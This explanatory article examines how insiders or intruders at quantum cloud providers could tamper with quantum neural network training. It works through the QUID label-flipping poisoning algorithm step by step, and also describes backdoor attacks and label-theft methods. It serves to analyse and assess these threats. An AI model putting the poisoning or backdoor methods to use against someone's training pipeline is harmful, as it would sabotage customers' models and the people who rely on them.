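# Integrity and availability risks of outsourcing quantum neural network training to quantum cloud providers

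## What does a customer send to a quantum cloud to train a quantum neural network?

A quantum neural network (QNN) is a machine-learning model in which a quantum computer does part of the calculation. Like an ordinary neural network, it has adjustable numbers, and training changes them until the model sorts examples into the right classes. Few organisations that want to train a QNN own a quantum computer. The machines need extreme cold and complicated control, so vendors keep them in remote data centres and let users reach them through the cloud (Nguyen, Krishnan and colleagues, *Quantum Cloud Computing*, 2024).

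Someone who works for the cloud provider, or who has broken into its systems, might alter the training data, the circuit or the results, and the customer might then pay for a model too poor to use. What such a person could do depends first on what the customer sends, which varies considerably between services.

### Qubits, shots and noise

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Its state is a combination of two basic states,

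$$|\psi\rangle = \alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle, \qquad |\alpha|^2 + |\beta|^2 = 1,$$

where the amplitudes α and β are complex numbers. Nobody can read the amplitudes directly. A measurement gives 0 with probability |α|² or 1 with probability |β|², and it destroys the combination in the process. Gates change the state in a controlled way. The most important ones here are the rotations R_X(θ), R_Y(θ) and R_Z(θ), which turn a single qubit's state by an angle θ about one of three axes. Another common gate, the CNOT, flips one qubit when a second qubit is in state 1. It can entangle the two, after which neither qubit has a state of its own. A circuit is a sequence of gates, usually with measurements at the end.

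Running a circuit once yields a string of 0s and 1s, which is nearly useless alone, so the machine repeats the circuit many times and averages the results. Each repetition is called a shot. QNNs mostly use an average known as the Pauli-Z expectation value, which counts every 0 as +1 and every 1 as −1, so it lies between −1 and 1. In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, 1,000 shots of a small circuit gave counts of 504 and 496, which would put this average within 0.01 of zero. The statistical error falls with the square root of the number of shots, so halving it takes four times as many shots. An example in IBM's *Estimator inputs and outputs* pairs 4,096 shots with a target precision of 0.015625, which is 1/√4096.

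Hardware adds errors of its own. Qubits lose their state over time, gates turn by slightly wrong angles, and the readout sometimes mistakes a 0 for a 1. One pair of amplitudes can't describe a qubit that may or may not have suffered an error, so physicists use a density matrix, written ρ, which covers noisy states as well as perfect ones. For a perfect qubit it is

$$\rho = \begin{pmatrix} |\alpha|^2 & \alpha\beta^* \\ \alpha^*\beta & |\beta|^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

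The diagonal holds the probabilities of measuring 0 and 1. The other two entries describe the superposition, and many kinds of noise shrink them. Four qubits need a 16-by-16 matrix. Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on quantum machine learning, give a standard model of noise, the depolarising channel:

$$\rho \;\longmapsto\; (1-p)\,\rho + \frac{p}{3}\sum_{P\in\{X,Y,Z\}} P\rho P.$$

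Here X, Y and Z are three kinds of error, and with probability p one of them, chosen at random, occurs on the qubit. X and Y reverse the sign of the Pauli-Z average, so the channel multiplies that average by 1 − 4p/3. With p at 3%, a true value of 0.80 becomes 0.77. The error accumulates as circuits get deeper, and a customer has to expect somewhat inaccurate numbers even from a provider that does everything right.

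### One data point through a four-qubit network

*Adversarial Data Poisoning Attacks on Quantum Machine Learning in the NISQ Era* (Kundu and Ghosh, 2024) divides a QNN into an encoding circuit, a parameterised circuit and measurements. ("NISQ" refers to today's noisy, medium-sized quantum machines.) The paper's four-qubit model is a hybrid that ends with a small classical layer.

Suppose a data point has four features, perhaps four numbers that summarise a small image. Preprocessing scales each one to an angle between 0 and 2π, because a rotation repeats after a full turn. Let the angles be 0.6, 1.6, 2.8 and 1.1. The encoding circuit then rotates each qubit by its own angle. With R_Y gates, a qubit that starts in state 0 ends up as

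$$R_Y(x)|0\rangle = \cos\tfrac{x}{2}\,|0\rangle + \sin\tfrac{x}{2}\,|1\rangle,$$

and its Pauli-Z average is cos x. Measuring at this point would give 0.83, −0.03, −0.94 and 0.45, which is just the data point in another form. (Kundu and Ghosh encode with R_Z gates. An R_Z rotation has no measurable effect on a qubit in state 0, so that kind of encoding needs another gate in front of it, typically a Hadamard gate, which puts the qubit into an equal superposition.)

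The next part is the parameterised circuit, which alternates rotations with entangling gates. The rotation angles are the adjustable numbers, and two layers with three rotations per qubit make 24 of them. The entangling gates make what happens to one qubit depend on the features that went into the others, so the model can respond to combinations of features.

The machine then measures all four qubits over many shots and returns four averages, such as 0.31, −0.62, 0.08 and 0.55. For each class, the classical layer multiplies each average by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score. The class with the highest score is the prediction. With four classes, the layer has 20 adjustable numbers, which an ordinary computer can handle easily.

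This example uses angle encoding, which requires one qubit per feature. Amplitude encoding writes the whole data point into the amplitudes of the joint state, so N features fit into log₂ N qubits (16 features in four qubits, for example). Nowmi and colleagues describe amplitude encoding as harder to run on current hardware because preparing the state is complex and sensitive to noise.

### The training loop

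Training starts from random angles. The customer has a set of data points with known labels, and a loss function turns the gap between prediction and label into one number. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. Each step then moves the adjustable numbers a little way downhill:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta^{(t)}),$$

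where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step and ∇L is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each number.

For the classical layer, ordinary calculus gives the slopes. For an angle θ_j inside the quantum circuit the slope splits into two factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \theta_j},$$

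where z_i is the average measured on qubit i. Only the first factor involves the label, and a laptop can compute it. The second is about the circuit alone, and estimating it takes quantum hardware. So the quantum computer never needs to know the right answer for any data point, which makes a large difference to what a customer has to give away.

The usual way to get the second factor is the parameter-shift rule. *Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Parameterized Quantum Models Under Noise* (2024) gives it, for rotation gates, as

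$$\frac{\partial \langle M\rangle}{\partial\theta_j} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\langle M\rangle\!\left(\theta_j+\tfrac{\pi}{2}\right) - \langle M\rangle\!\left(\theta_j-\tfrac{\pi}{2}\right)\right],$$

where ⟨M⟩ is the measured average. The single-qubit rotation above is an easy check. Its average is cos θ, so at θ = 0.6 the two shifted runs give −0.565 and 0.565, half the difference is −0.565, and that is exactly −sin 0.6, the true slope. The shift is a quarter turn, large enough for the difference to stand out from shot error. *Evaluating analytic gradients on quantum hardware* (2018) derives the rule for every gate whose generator has two distinct eigenvalues, a class that includes the rotations, and arrives at two extra circuit evaluations per parameter. Where one parameter controls several gates, the rule shifts each gate separately and adds up the results.

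With 24 angles, one data point needs 48 shifted circuits. A batch of 32 data points needs 1,536, plus 32 unshifted circuits to compute the loss.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is the cheaper alternative. It picks a random sign for every angle, moves all the angles at once by a small amount c in those directions, evaluates the loss, and then does the same in the opposite directions. The gradient estimate is

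$$\hat g = \frac{L(\theta + c\,u) - L(\theta - c\,u)}{2c}\,u,$$

with u the list of signs. As the review *Hybrid Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) puts the comparison, parameter-shift costs 2p evaluations per step for p parameters, and SPSA costs two however large p is. The batch of 32 would need 64 circuits. There is a catch, which *Adaptive directional gradients for parameterised quantum circuits* (2026) explains: the variance of the estimate grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so SPSA takes more steps and the total cost comes out comparable. In practice SPSA has still worked well at the sizes people have tried.

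*Generative learning of time series with holographic quantum circuit sampling* (2026) reports a training run on quantum hardware that took about 210 circuit evaluations of 2,000 shots each and about 630 seconds of billed machine time, including monitoring runs. The training consisted of 50 SPSA updates, each using two random directions and therefore four evaluations. The model generated time series, and a classifier that runs a separate circuit for each data point would need many more evaluations.

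### When the customer runs the loop

IBM's *Choose the right execution mode* divides this kind of training into four steps: prepare the circuit, evaluate the cost on the quantum processor, pass the result to a classical optimiser, and adjust the parameters before returning to the second step. Only the evaluation needs rented hardware, so a customer can run the other steps on its own computers and send the provider only circuits.

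At IBM those circuits go to a service that most of the literature knows as Qiskit Runtime. IBM (2026) renamed it IBM Quantum Compute Service in July 2026, and "Qiskit Runtime" now means the software that executes jobs on the quantum computer itself. The customer's program calls an open-source library, the library submits a job to the cloud service, and the service checks the account, queues the job and routes it to a machine. A job for the Estimator, IBM's tool for computing averages, has room for four things:

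- the circuit;
- the observables, meaning the quantities to average, such as Pauli-Z on each qubit;
- values for the circuit's parameters;
- optionally, a target precision.

Averages and their standard errors come back. There is no field for labels.

Amazon Braket, AWS's quantum service, works similarly. AWS's *How Amazon Braket works* calls the basic unit a "quantum task", which consists of the circuit, the measurement instructions, the number of shots and metadata. Braket returns the results to a storage bucket in the customer's account.

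The features do leave the customer's computer, though, as rotation angles, and anyone who knows how the customer scaled them can turn them back into data. Kundu and Ghosh describe today's practice as encoding one sample at a time and sending it off for execution, but a single IBM Estimator job can carry a whole array of parameter values. In IBM's example, one job requests 300 averages, from 100 sets of parameters and three observables. A customer could put an entire batch into such an array, with four columns for the features and 24 for the trainable angles. This arrangement differs from others in that the customer's computer decides, after each result, what to send next.

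In IBM's ordinary job mode, every iteration waits in the queue again, and the machine's behaviour can drift during the wait, so later steps may give worse results than earlier ones. IBM suggests sessions for iterative work. According to IBM's *Introduction to Quantum Compute execution modes*, the customer has exclusive use of the machine during a session, and not even calibration jobs can run. Users on IBM's Open Plan cannot submit session jobs.

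Amazon Braket usually passes the circuit to another company. AWS's *Security of Amazon Braket Hardware Providers* explains that third parties host the quantum processors, outside AWS facilities. AWS sends them only what they need to process the circuit, without account information, and forbids them to store or use it for anything else. The data is encrypted in transit and at rest, but the hardware company has to decrypt it to run the circuit. AWS has these companies' security audited periodically.

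### When the provider runs the loop

The other way is to upload everything and let the provider run the training loop. Braket sells this as Hybrid Jobs. The customer supplies a training script or a software container and picks a device. According to AWS's *Working with Amazon Braket Hybrid Jobs*, Braket waits for the device, starts an ordinary server, runs the script there, stores the results and shuts the server down. The script sends its circuits to the quantum processor, where they go ahead of other customers' tasks in the queue. AWS promises better performance than running the loop from the customer's own environment, and lists quantum machine learning among the uses.

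AWS's *Key concepts for Hybrid Jobs* lists the inputs to a job: the script and any files it depends on, the input data, hyperparameters such as the learning rate, and, if the customer wants to resume earlier work, checkpoints from a previous job. Local data files go to Amazon's storage service and then into the container. The customer gets back whatever the script saves, which would normally include the trained parameters, along with the results of the individual quantum tasks and any metrics the script reports, such as the training loss. The input data must include the labels, because the script needs them to compute the loss. One AWS example trains a quantum model on 208 sonar recordings of 60 features each, each labelled M for mine or R for rock. That example uses a simulator, but the customer can choose a quantum processor instead.

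IBM's nearest equivalent is Qiskit Serverless, which lets customers upload programs and run them on IBM's classical computers. *Introduction to Qiskit Serverless* says it is experimental and available only on the Premium, Flex and On-Prem plans. Customers can also upload data files, and *Manage Qiskit Serverless compute and data resources* shows how a remote program unpacks and reads them.

IBM's catalogue also has a product for which the customer doesn't write the training program. IBM's *Singularity Machine Learning* describes this product, a beta function by the company Multiverse Computing. The customer uploads a labelled training set and calls a "fit" action, and the function trains a classifier. IBM's *Multiverse Singularity Machine Learning API reference* lists both the training data and the labels as required inputs. The classifier is an ensemble of classical models, decision trees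 by default, which a quantum algorithm helps to optimise. It is not a QNN, but the product shows that a quantum cloud already takes in labelled data and returns a trained model.

| | Customer runs the loop | Provider runs the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit structure | Leaves with the jobs | Leaves in the training program |
| Features | Leave as rotation angles | Leave as a data file |
| Labels | Stay | Leave as a data file |
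| Trainable angles | Leave at every step | Arise on the provider's computers |
| Classical layer, loss function, optimiser | Stay | Leave in the training program |
| Learning rate and other settings | Stay | Leave |
| What comes back | Averages or counts for each circuit | Saved model, task results, metrics |

Real set-ups may not fit neatly into one column. A customer who runs the training loop from a notebook hosted by AWS has already put the labels on Amazon's computers. In a Hybrid Job, the labels reach the AWS server but need not go on to the company that owns the quantum processor, which needs only the circuits. So even when a customer uploads everything, AWS and the processor's owner can have access to different parts of it.

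Kundu and Ghosh's attack relies on the upload arrangement. They acknowledge that the pipeline sent samples one at a time when they wrote, but predict that customers will probably switch to a more efficient method to avoid network delays. Braket now offers the upload arrangement and advertises its speed, which supports their prediction. However, the arrangement is optional, and the service guides include no figures for how many customers train QNNs this way.

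### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Kundu and Ghosh give integrity and availability as their main concern. Integrity means that the data and circuit are what the customer specified, and the results are what the machine produced. If someone changes 200 of the 1,000 labels in an uploaded training file, the run has lost its integrity, even if the model still works well. Availability means that the customer can use the service and gets a usable model when it needs one. If a model delivered on the day of a product launch guesses no better than chance, the customer has an availability problem, whatever the cause. Changed labels may well be the cause, so one act of tampering can harm both integrity and availability.

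Confidentiality is a separate matter and means that only people the customer has authorised can read the data and the model. An employee who copies a hospital's training records breaches it even if the records are unchanged. Some protections serve only this purpose. For example, IBM keeps a current customer's data for three years unless the customer deletes it, but customers can mark a job as private, and IBM then deletes the inputs once the job is complete and the results once someone has read them (IBM, 2026). This leaves less data to steal, but it gives the customer no evidence that the results are the ones the quantum computer produced.

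## Who could tamper with the training, and what would they need?

A threat model describes who an attacker is, what they want, and what they can see and change. Kundu and Ghosh wrote one for QUID (Quantum Indiscriminate Data Poisoning), an attack that gives training examples the wrong labels. In their model, a customer scales its training data and sends the data and the QNN to a quantum cloud for training. Someone inside that cloud, whose presence the customer doesn't suspect, changes some of the labels before training begins. That person could be an employee who helps run the service or an outsider who has broken in.

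The attacker wants the model to do as badly as possible on the whole test set. They relabel a fraction ε of the training examples, called the poison ratio, and add no new ones. Most of the paper's experiments use 700 training examples, so at ε = 0.5 the attacker relabels 350 of them.

For this to work, several things have to be true:

- The customer uploads both the data and the QNN.
- The upload includes the labels, and the attacker can change them.
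- A hostile person has access to the provider's systems.
- The attacker knows the encoding circuit, though not necessarily the rest of the QNN or the training settings.
- The customer can't step in after submitting the job.

Kundu and Ghosh ran all their training on a desktop processor, so their experiments show how wrong labels affect a model but not whether anyone in a real cloud could change those labels. The documentation of actual services is a better guide to whether such tampering is possible.

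### Where the labels are

An attacker most needs access to the labels. QUID overwrites the labels of the chosen examples and uses the labels of the others to find which class lies furthest away. But if the customer runs the training loop, the labels stay on its own computers.

*Quantum Data Breach* (Upadhyay and Ghosh, 2024) describes this situation. It examines the theft of training data, where the thief's main obstacle is the missing labels. Ghosh also co-wrote the QUID paper, so the two threat models come from the same research group, but they differ in what the customer sends.

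*Quantum Data Breach* describes a thief who guesses the training labels from the model's predictions. The model makes a prediction for each data point in every epoch (one pass through the training set), and these predictions become more accurate as training goes on. The thief records them and takes a vote that gives more weight to later epochs. If a data point gets the predictions A, B and B with weights 1, 2 and 4, B wins by 6 to 1. Four ordinary classifiers then check the resulting labels. If all four disagree with a label, the thief replaces it when the classifiers are confident enough and otherwise discards the data point. In simulations, about 90% of the extracted labels were correct.

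Guessing the labels well doesn't let the thief change them, because the customer's program reads its own list, not the thief's copy. QUID as published therefore cannot work on a customer who computes the loss locally.

The provider could still get much the same effect by altering circuits. Suppose the customer asks for the averages of image 17, a handwritten 1, and the provider runs image 42, a handwritten 7, in its place. The customer's program then computes

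$$L_{17} = -\log p_\theta(y_{17}\mid x_{42}) \quad\text{instead of}\quad -\log p_\theta(y_{17}\mid x_{17}),$$

where x is the image, y the label and p_θ the probability that the model gives to that label. This is exactly the loss for a picture of a 7 with the label 1. The attacker would have to make the same swap in the shifted circuits that give the gradient, and guessed labels would help in choosing pairs from different classes. But this is tampering with circuits, which takes different access from editing a data file.

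An attacker can flip the labels only if the service receives them, as Braket's Hybrid Jobs does. In AWS's *Using embedded simulators in Amazon Braket Hybrid Jobs*, Braket loads the file of labelled sonar recordings onto the server that runs the training script, and anyone who could edit that file could relabel a mine as a rock. The classifier function that Multiverse Computing offers through IBM can read the labels from a separate file, so an attacker might not need to edit the features.

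The company that owns Braket's quantum processor doesn't need the training labels, so flipping them would require access to AWS's systems or the customer's own account.

### Insiders, intruders and stolen accounts

Kundu and Ghosh assume that a hostile person is present and cite no case of one sabotaging a customer's training, but it's still normal to plan for this. In *Entangled Threats* (2025), Debus, Wendlinger and colleagues count disgruntled employees and compromised contractors as a serious danger because they already have privileges. The team, which includes Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the quantum computer maker AQT, also complains that papers on quantum machine learning often make unrealistic assumptions about what attackers can do.

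Providers do take precautions. AWS (2023) announced that an outside auditor had validated Braket's security controls for the first time, as part of a SOC-2 audit, a common type for cloud services. The audit excludes the companies that own the quantum processors because AWS doesn't fully control them. AWS has a separate list of controls for those companies, derived from SOC-2. It also regularly carries out penetration tests, in which testers try to break in.

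The SOC-2 audit covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. AWS does not list SOC-2's remaining category, processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. The audit therefore did not assess the category most relevant to altered training data, although its security criteria do bear on unauthorised changes.

AWS cites the flaw in Log4j, a popular logging library, as an example of an emergency that it handles together with the hardware companies. The flaw let intruders run their own code on other people's servers. According to IBM's *Securing your data*, IBM encrypts stored data with a randomly generated key. This protects the customer if someone steals a disk, but a training program has to work on decrypted data, and someone who controls the program can change what it reads.

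An attacker might be able to tamper with the training without breaking into the provider, using only a stolen password with permission to write to the storage that holds the training files. Under AWS's division of responsibility, customers look after their own content and security settings. Kundu and Ghosh's threat model places the attacker inside the cloud and doesn't cover this route, although the damage to the neural network would be the same.

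### What the attacker has to know

Kundu and Ghosh assume the attacker has grey-box access, meaning partial knowledge of the model. The attacker has the training data and the encoding circuit, but may know nothing about the parameterised circuit, the loss function or the optimiser. Kundu and Ghosh argue that this is realistic because a customer has to specify how its data enters the QNN. They contrast it with the strongest classical poisoning attacks, which also need the model and the training procedure, and sometimes the test data.

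The safest of these assumptions is that the attacker knows the encoding circuit, because even a customer who runs the training loop reveals it. When the customer sends IBM a batch as one array to compute the loss, the trainable angles are the same in every row and only the features vary, so anyone who looks at the array can tell which gates encode the data.

When the provider runs the training loop, the assumption understates the attacker's access. The training script reveals everything else about the training, and Braket stores it in the same storage service as the data, so an insider who can open one can probably open the other. Such a person wouldn't need QUID, since they could raise the learning rate until training fails or overwrite the trained parameters at the end. QUID's low requirements matter more if the provider restricts its staff so tightly that an attacker can reach only the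 data and the encoding circuit.

Braket customers can intervene during training. They can watch the training loss in near-real time, cancel a job, and add their own checks to the training script, since they write it. The claim that customers can't intervene fits the Multiverse function better, because they don't control its training code.

### Other threat models

*HarmQ* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors, takes a different view of what the cloud makes possible. A backdoor leaves a model accurate on normal inputs but makes it give a chosen answer whenever an input contains a hidden pattern, the trigger. The paper argues that only a black-box attacker is realistic, because users of cloud platforms can only provide data and choose among predefined configurations. Such an attacker knows nothing about the model and slips bad examples into the training data. This could be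 a dishonest data supplier or a contributor to a crowd-sourced dataset.

That description doesn't match the main services. IBM and Braket customers write their own circuits, and only something like the Multiverse function comes close to a fixed menu. The reasoning also has a gap, because limits on what customers can do don't restrict the provider's employees. *HarmQ* is right about data suppliers, who are a threat under either arrangement. Running the training loop locally doesn't help if the labels are already wrong when the customer receives them.

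The same year, an overlapping team assumed nearly the opposite. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker control of the entire training process. A malicious or compromised training provider chooses the poisoned examples and their labels, runs the optimiser and updates the QNN's parameters. It can also use the quantum states from before the measurement, which a simulator supplies directly. On real hardware, the provider would have to reconstruct them from many measurements. The provider leaves only the customer's requested circuit design unchanged, so the returned model has the right structure and passes ordinary validation.

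The paper says this setting "naturally matches many practical QNN workflows", because the organisation that trains a QNN may not be the one that uses it. This is plausible for an upload service. The two papers don't really conflict over what each attacker could do. The problem is *HarmQ*'s claim that only its attacker is realistic. Both attackers also want the model to stay accurate on clean inputs, so that the customer suspects nothing. Kundu and Ghosh's attacker wants an unusable model, which harms availability as well as integrity and is much easier to notice.

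Nowmi and colleagues sort attacks by how much access they take:

- **Black-box** attackers can query the model or influence data from third parties. Ordinary label flipping by a malicious data contributor belongs here.
- **Grey-box** attackers see part of the pipeline, such as encoded states or compiled circuits. This is where the survey puts QUID, with the cloud provider as a typical attacker.
- **White-box** attackers see and control everything, including the parameters and the hardware. The typical example is an insider with full access.

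The levels are useful for comparing experiments, but they are a poor guide to who can flip labels. Flipping labels requires write access to the file that the training program reads, which a data supplier can have without knowing anything about the model. If the customer computes the loss on its own computers, even an engineer with complete control of the quantum processor can't flip the labels.

### Five points where someone could tamper

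The training data is only one target. The table lists five and shows how access changes when the provider runs the loop.

| Target | Who can reach it if the customer runs the loop | Who can reach it if the provider runs the loop | What suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data suppliers and the customer's staff. The provider can change features, as rotation angles, but not labels. | Data suppliers, the customer's staff, and insiders or intruders at the provider | Integrity, and availability if the model becomes unusable |
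| Compiled circuit | The cloud service and the processor's operator | The cloud service and the processor's operator | Integrity, and availability if jobs fail or the model becomes unusable |
| Choice of hardware | The cloud service, which routes the job | The cloud service, or the training program if it picks the machine | Integrity if the job runs on a different machine from the one specified; availability if the machine is slow or too noisy |
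| Measurement results | The processor's operator, the cloud service, and anyone who can write to the customer's storage | The same people, plus anyone who controls the training server | Integrity, and availability if results are late, missing or badly wrong |
| Classical optimiser | The customer's staff | Insiders or intruders at the provider, and the maker of a ready-made function | Integrity, and availability if training stalls or fails |

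A compiled circuit uses only the gates that a particular machine supports and assigns each step to physical qubits. IBM's customers have had to compile their circuits before submitting them since March 2024, according to IBM's *Update to Qiskit Runtime Primitives* (2024). IBM made the change partly to keep heavy classical computation off its service. As a side effect, customers now have a copy of the compiled circuit they asked IBM to run, though this doesn't prove that the machine ran it.

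Braket normally compiles circuits before running them, so the service has a legitimate reason to rewrite them. AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces verbatim compilation for quantum circuits* (2021) describes an option to run a circuit exactly as the customer defined it. This prevents unwanted optimisation, but a malicious compiler could ignore the instruction. Hybrid Jobs can also compile a circuit once and reuse it while the angles change, so one malicious edit to the compiled version could affect every later training step.

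The choice of machine is often automatic. The Multiverse function uses the machine with the fewest waiting jobs unless the customer names one, and IBM's sample code for the Estimator also selects the least busy machine. In both cases, an attacker who could misreport the queues might steer a job to a noisier processor without violating the customer's instructions.

Cloud services can process measurement results before returning them to the customer. In IBM's Estimator example, the service randomises the measurements and corrects for readout errors before it returns the averages, and to the customer a false correction would look much like a real one. On Braket, at least two organisations, the hardware company and AWS, handle the results before the customer sees them.

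Other customers may also be able to interfere. Debus and colleagues describe how a co-tenant, a user who shares the quantum machine, could flood it with jobs that create noise and degrade its performance for everyone. The attacker needs no access to the victim's data or circuits. IBM sessions offer some protection because they give one customer exclusive use of the machine.

The optimiser is the easiest target to protect, since the customer can run it on a laptop if the QNN is small. If it runs on the provider's server, an attacker could delay training by slowing the optimiser down, without falsifying any data. Braket gives a hybrid job priority on the quantum processor only if the job sends a new task every few minutes, so a job with a slow enough optimiser could lose its priority. The model would then be trained correctly but arrive late.

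## How can changed labels ruin a quantum neural network?

A QNN learns to recognize a handwritten 7 from images labeled 7. If someone relabels enough of those images as 1s, the QNN learns to classify 7s as 1s, even though the circuit and the quantum computer work correctly.

Attacks like this are older than quantum machine learning. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort classical attacks by what the attacker changes and what the attacker wants. Under that scheme, QUID is an untargeted label modification attack. Wiebe and Siva Kumar (2017), in *Hardening Quantum Machine Learning Against Adversaries*, defined poisoning as replacing a fraction of the training vectors with ones the attacker chooses, though they were mainly interested in defences. QUID adds a rule for choosing which wrong labels to assign, based on the encoded quantum states.

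### Encoder state similarity

Two images of a 0 usually have similar features, so the encoding circuit rotates the qubits by similar angles and produces similar states. Kundu and Ghosh call this encoder state similarity (ESS). Suppose x₁ and x₂ belong to one class and x₃ to another, and φ(x) is the density matrix that comes out of the encoding circuit for x. A good encoding should then satisfy

$$d(\varphi(x_1),\varphi(x_2)) < d(\varphi(x_1),\varphi(x_3)),$$

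where d is a distance between density matrices. QUID uses the Frobenius distance. To compute it, subtract one matrix from the other entry by entry, square the size of each difference, add up the squares and take the square root:

$$d(\sigma,\rho) = \|\sigma-\rho\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}|\sigma_{ij}-\rho_{ij}|^2}.$$

The distance between identical states is 0. Two noiseless states can be at most √2 (about 1.41) apart, and at that distance a single measurement can distinguish them with certainty.

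Kundu and Ghosh checked whether real data behaves this way. They reduced four image datasets to four classes each and compressed every image to eight numbers. For each test image, they found the class whose encoded states were closest on average. Under simulated noise, this was the correct class for 91.7% of images in MNIST-4 (the handwritten digits 0 to 3), 90.7% in Fashion-4, 86.3% in Letters-4 and 75.0% in Kuzushiji-4 (cursive Japanese characters). Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The trace norm, another distance measure, was about as accurate but took 9.8 seconds, compared with 2.2 for the first measure.

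These are good scores for a method that involves no training, and Kundu and Ghosh also suggest using ESS to judge an encoding before training a QNN with it. However, the check is about the nearest class, while QUID assigns the furthest one, so high scores show that the classes form real clusters but not that the furthest label is the most harmful.

### The QUID algorithm

Take the earlier case of 700 training examples and a poison ratio of 0.5, with four classes.

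1. Split the examples into 350 to relabel and 350 to leave alone.
2. Run all 700 through the encoding circuit and obtain a density matrix for each.
3. Take one of the examples to relabel, compute its distance to every untouched example, and average the distances class by class.
4. Give the example the label of the class with the largest average, and repeat for the other 349.

In symbols, the new label of example i is

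$$y_i^{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{c}\; \frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{\rho\in S_c} d(\rho_i,\rho),$$

where S_c contains the encoded states of the untouched examples in class c. With four qubits, this means 122,500 comparisons between 16-by-16 matrices, a small job for a desktop computer.

The algorithm doesn't exclude the true class when it chooses a new label. An odd example that lies further from its own class than from any other would keep its correct label, so the share of wrong labels can fall slightly below ε.

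Nowmi and colleagues repeated the attack with nine qubits and 7,000 MNIST training images. Comparing every pair of images would take millions of calculations, so they computed one prototype density matrix per class in advance and measured each example's distance to the ten prototypes. This can occasionally give a different label than averaging the distances to individual examples. That average tends to be larger for a widely scattered class, but if the prototype is the average state of its class, the distance to it doesn't reflect the scatter.

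### A one-qubit example

Take a single feature, encoded as an R_Y rotation by an angle x. The density matrix is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1+\cos x & \sin x\\ \sin x & 1-\cos x\end{pmatrix}.$$

Let there be three classes, with all the untouched examples of A at 0°, of B at 60° and of C at 150°. The attacker wants to relabel an example at 10°, which belongs to A. Its density matrix and that of class C are

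$$\rho(10^\circ)\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.992&0.087\\0.087&0.008\end{pmatrix},\qquad \rho(150^\circ)\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.067&0.250\\0.250&0.933\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries differ by 0.925 and the others by 0.163. The squares add up to about 1.77, and the square root is 1.33. For this encoding, the distance between two states can also be computed directly as √2·|sin(Δ/2)|, where Δ is the difference between their angles.

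| Class | Angle | Difference from the example | Frobenius distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true class) | 0° | 10° | 0.12 |
| B | 60° | 50° | 0.60 |
| C | 150° | 140° | 1.33 |

The attacker therefore labels the example C.

Noise makes little difference here. The depolarising channel with a 5% error probability multiplies all three distances by 0.933, so their order stays the same. With several qubits, noise can shrink some distances more than others, which could change their order.

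### Why the attacker doesn't train a model

Kundu and Ghosh contrast QUID with an older classical attack that tries every label for each example and keeps the one that gives the largest loss. That attacker has to train the victim's model, or a copy of it, which would be expensive on quantum hardware. A QUID attacker can skip the training because the encoding circuit has no trainable angles, so its output depends only on the features.

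A general property of quantum circuits makes the shortcut more reasonable than it may sound. A noiseless parameterised circuit applies the same operation U to every encoded state, and

$$\|U\sigma U^\dagger - U\rho U^\dagger\|_F = \|\sigma-\rho\|_F.$$

The trainable circuit rotates all the encoded states together, so the distances between them stay the same whatever angles training arrives at. The rotation only affects which differences between the states the measurements detect and which they miss. The distances the attacker computes before training are therefore still correct afterward. This no longer holds if the QNN encodes the features again between its trainable layers, an option Nowmi and colleagues describe.

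### Why consistent labels do more damage than random ones

In Kundu and Ghosh's experiments, QUID lowered accuracy much more than random flipping did. They attribute this to the furthest label putting very different states into the same class. But *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) shows theoretically that, for a single example, the wrong label with the most influence on an ideal classifier is the most plausible one, the class that already ranks second for that input. For example, labeling a 7 that looks a bit like a 1 as a 1 does more harm than labeling it as a 0.

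A simpler explanation is that QUID's wrong labels agree with each other. This argument isn't in the QUID paper. It is a count of labels, and it needs four assumptions:

- The attacker alters the same fraction ε of every class.
- The classes don't overlap, so an ideal model could get every example right.
- There are enough examples for chance variation not to matter.
- The model learns the most common label for each kind of input and doesn't memorise individual examples.

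In each class, a fraction 1 − ε of the examples keep the true label. If all the altered ones get the same wrong label, that label has a share of ε, and it outnumbers the true one once ε exceeds 0.5. Random flipping spreads the altered examples over all K − 1 wrong labels, where K is the number of classes. Each wrong label then has a share of ε/(K − 1), and it overtakes the true label only when

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{K-1} > 1-\varepsilon \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \varepsilon > \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

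The threshold is 0.75 for four classes and 0.9 for ten. The table shows the labels on 100 examples of one class in a four-class problem.

| Poison ratio | True label | The wrong label, if all altered examples get the same one | Each wrong label, if spread evenly over three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | about 17 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 | 30 |

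Most of Kundu and Ghosh's experiments use a poison ratio of 0.5. At that ratio, a wrong label assigned consistently is as common as the true label, but when wrong labels are assigned at random, the true label is still three times as common as each of them. This difference alone could explain much of the gap between the two attacks.

QUID can give different wrong labels to members of the same class. In the one-qubit example, a member of B at 60° gets the label C, but one at 80° gets the label A because it lies further from A than from C. Nearly identical examples still get the same wrong label, because the rule uses only their features. A model flexible enough to tell the two kinds of B apart would face the 0.5 threshold for each kind. For a cruder model, the wrong labels in B would be a mixture of A and C. Oyen and colleagues put the threshold at s/(s + 1) when the altered examples are spread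 evenly over s wrong labels, which is about 0.67 for two.

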